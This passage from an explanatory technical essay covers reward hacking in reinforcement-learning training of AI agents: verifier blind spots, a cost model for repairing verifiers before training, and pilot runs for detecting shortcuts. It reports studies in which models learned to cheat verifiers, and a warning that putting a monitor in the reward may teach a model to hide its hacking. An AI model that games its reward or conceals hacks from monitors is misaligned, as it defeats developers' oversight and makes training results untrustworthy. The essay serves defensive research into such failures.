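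These are single figures from a company that sells training services. The experiment's hidden reward was separate from the task, whereas in the invented case a shortcut and a real solution would earn the same reward. The danger on tasks the model can't solve should be at least as great, but the experiment didn't test this.

**The verifier can't be improved with reasonable effort.** In the olympiad project, the panel accepted 25 proofs, and an independent jury gave 23 of them full marks. No rule for combining the panel's judgements could separate the two incorrect proofs from the correct ones. Adding eight judgements from a third version of the model removed only two proofs, both correct.

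Adding verifiers helps if their blind spots differ. In a simulation, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) required four verifiers with independent blind spots to agree before accepting an output. The blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40, but each output needed four verifier calls. The rate would fall less with verifiers that share mistakes.

If neither approach works, the loop should normally be limited to harness edits and audits of newly passing outputs. Some developers instead train with a second check that removes the reward from detected shortcuts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model-based judge examines submissions that pass the tests and gives zero reward to those it classes as hacks. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that including a monitor in the reward may teach the model to hide its hacking. They suggest choosing a training recipe that delays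 hacking, then stopping training before hacking takes over. The prompt orders they selected this way delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Their method works only for shortcuts that a detector can recognise.

**Some changes can't be undone.** A weight update can be reversed if a copy of the old weights was saved. Without a copy, the sign-off rule requires a person to approve the update, however strong the verifier is. If the agent can publish software or delete data, the harness should also hold those actions in a queue until a person approves them, because approving the weight update alone doesn't protect against a rare mistake after release.

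### The cost of training now and of repairing first

A simple comparison uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that training finds and exploits a verifier error
- p′ is the same chance after the repair
- S is the cost of a spoiled run
- R is the cost of the repair

The expected costs are then

training now: p × S

repairing first: R + p′ × S.

Repairing the verifier first is cheaper if R is less than (p − p′) × S. Suppose a spoiled run costs $100,000 (S) in computing, staff time and retraining, and a $10,000 repair (R) cuts the chance of exploitation from 30% (p) to 5% (p′). Training immediately has an expected cost of $30,000, against $15,000 for repairing first. If the other figures stay the same, repairing first is cheaper whenever p is above 15%.

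The least reliable number in the formula is p. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, which suggests 25%. But the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 65%, and another verifier may be easier or harder to exploit. An engineer can still use the formula by asking whether p could plausibly be below the break-even point.

The answer often changes for small experiments. Deng and colleagues' 325 training runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, an average of 28 each. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $55. Spending $10,000 on the verifier to protect one such run makes no sense if the team will audit the result and discard the weights.

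A spoiled run costs far more if nobody notices it before release. If S rises to $500,000, training now has an expected cost of $150,000 and repairing first costs $35,000. An irreversible change also raises S, perhaps so much that expected cost is no longer a sensible guide.

### Objections to repairing first

The rule asks for repairs only until the verifier's remaining errors are rare, scattered or out of the agent's reach. No verifier is perfect, so requiring perfection would rule out training altogether. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a practical version. Before training, the developers had agents search the environments for hacks over repeated rounds of cleanup. During training, they continued to audit transcripts and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. The rate of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. That figure leaves out any hacks the audits missed, but the project shows that a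 team can repair the worst faults and train with some left.

Another objection is that some noise is harmless. The noise-tolerance studies support this for random errors, and the rule allows training on them. *Checking the Checkers* adds a less obvious group of errors, which are tied to particular inputs and which the model can't trigger. These errors gradually lower accuracy or have a limited effect, so they may not need urgent repair.

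We can't assume that label errors are random in a self-improving loop, however, because the loop often selects its own failures for training. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) studied this with a model that answers questions about images. When a person checked 100 of the model's apparent failures, 37 had the wrong label. In a broader sample, the person disagreed with the stored label on only 17% of pairs. A wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure, so collecting failures also collects bad labels.

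Training on those failures without checking them lowered accuracy on a carefully labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%. Most of the loss was on negated questions, where the model had learned to answer from the wording and ignore the image. None of the study's ordinary development benchmarks showed this. The invented coding agent has a similar problem, since 22% of its apparent failures are valid solutions.

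A stronger objection is that training itself exposes verifier faults, including some that no prior audit would find. *Maco-RL* and *MiMo-V2.6* both support this, though their developers found the weaknesses by examining what the models did in training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy was falling. The reward gave credit for good working habits even when the answer was wrong, and only held-out accuracy revealed the problem. Training can therefore help find faults if someone checks the outputs, and a team can get that benefit from a run whose weights it doesn't plan to keep.

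The cost of delay belongs in R. In the $100,000 example, repairing first has a $15,000 advantage before counting delay, so it's still the better choice if the delay costs less than that. Only weight training has to wait for the whole repair. Meanwhile, engineers can fix tool faults whose effect they can confirm without the verifier, such as a shell that loses its working directory.

### Pilot runs

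The engineer runs a pilot with the planned tasks, verifier and training settings for a limited number of steps, then audits the outputs and adds any new shortcuts to the labelled sample. The engineer also deletes the pilot's weights, because keeping them would carry any undetected shortcut into the main run.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes close to this use. It combines an audit of the verifier with a short pilot that measures how many steps produce an update. Together, they predicted whether a run would be hacked, stop learning or be diluted by noise. A pilot of about 50 steps could have caught both the stalled learning under the outcome-only verifier and the padding under the sufficiency proxy. By then, the padding was already visible in the number of cited features.

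Deng and colleagues use small runs to forecast larger ones. Their SimHack simulator records how often a model solves each programming problem, hacks it or fails. It learns from a few reference runs how success or hacking on one problem changes behaviour on the others. It then simulates a new recipe many times to predict the *onset*, which they define as the first step where at least half of the outputs are hacks.

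After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11%. Using five real runs of each target recipe to predict the median in other runs gave a larger error, 24%, because onset varies so much from run to run. A single pilot run is therefore weak evidence about when hacking will begin.

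They also found that a higher initial hacking rate didn't necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Onset tended to come earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when easy problems came first. A pilot that changes these settings to save money may therefore miss a problem that appears in the main run. The simulator also has limits, because both models came from the Qwen family, the problems came from one collection, and a detector could recognise the two shortcuts.

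The pilot also has to run long enough for rare shortcuts to spread. In another Prime Intellect experiment, a hidden word that began in 7.8% of texts reached half of them after 11 steps. A word that began in 0.31% took 45 steps, and one that began in 0.16% was just short of half at step 100. A 20-step pilot would have exposed the first word but could easily have missed the other two. These runs took about 30 minutes and cost as little as $0.64, but a small model may be unable to find shortcuts that a larger one can.

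Even a successful pilot supports training only for about as long as the pilot lasted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training new models from scratch. The new models performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But performance on the glucose task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new model for the same number of steps as the repair.

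The value of a pilot depends mainly on d, its chance of revealing an exploitable error that the main run would find. In the earlier cost example, the repair removes five sixths of the risk. If the team repairs the verifier only when a pilot costing C finds a problem, the expected cost is

C + p × [d × R + (1 − 5d/6) × S].

With a pilot costing $1,000, the total is $17,800 if d is 60% and $13,400 if d is 80%. Repairing first costs $15,000, so the pilot is cheaper only if it would reveal at least 73% of exploitable errors. No study has measured d for a realistic verifier. If the labelled sample already contains a shortcut that works on many tasks, the repair need not wait for a pilot to confirm it. A pilot is more useful after the known errors have been repaired, to test whether training exposes new ones.

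For the coding agent, three pilots of 100 steps with different random seeds would be a reasonable start. The repaired verifier has a hacked share of about 3%. If the engineer audits 100 accepted outputs before a pilot and 100 at the end, a rise to 10% would be about twice its standard error, which is enough to justify reading more outputs before the main run. If all three pilots look clean, the main run can begin. Its first full audit is due before step 100, with more after that because the pilots provide little evidence about later steps.
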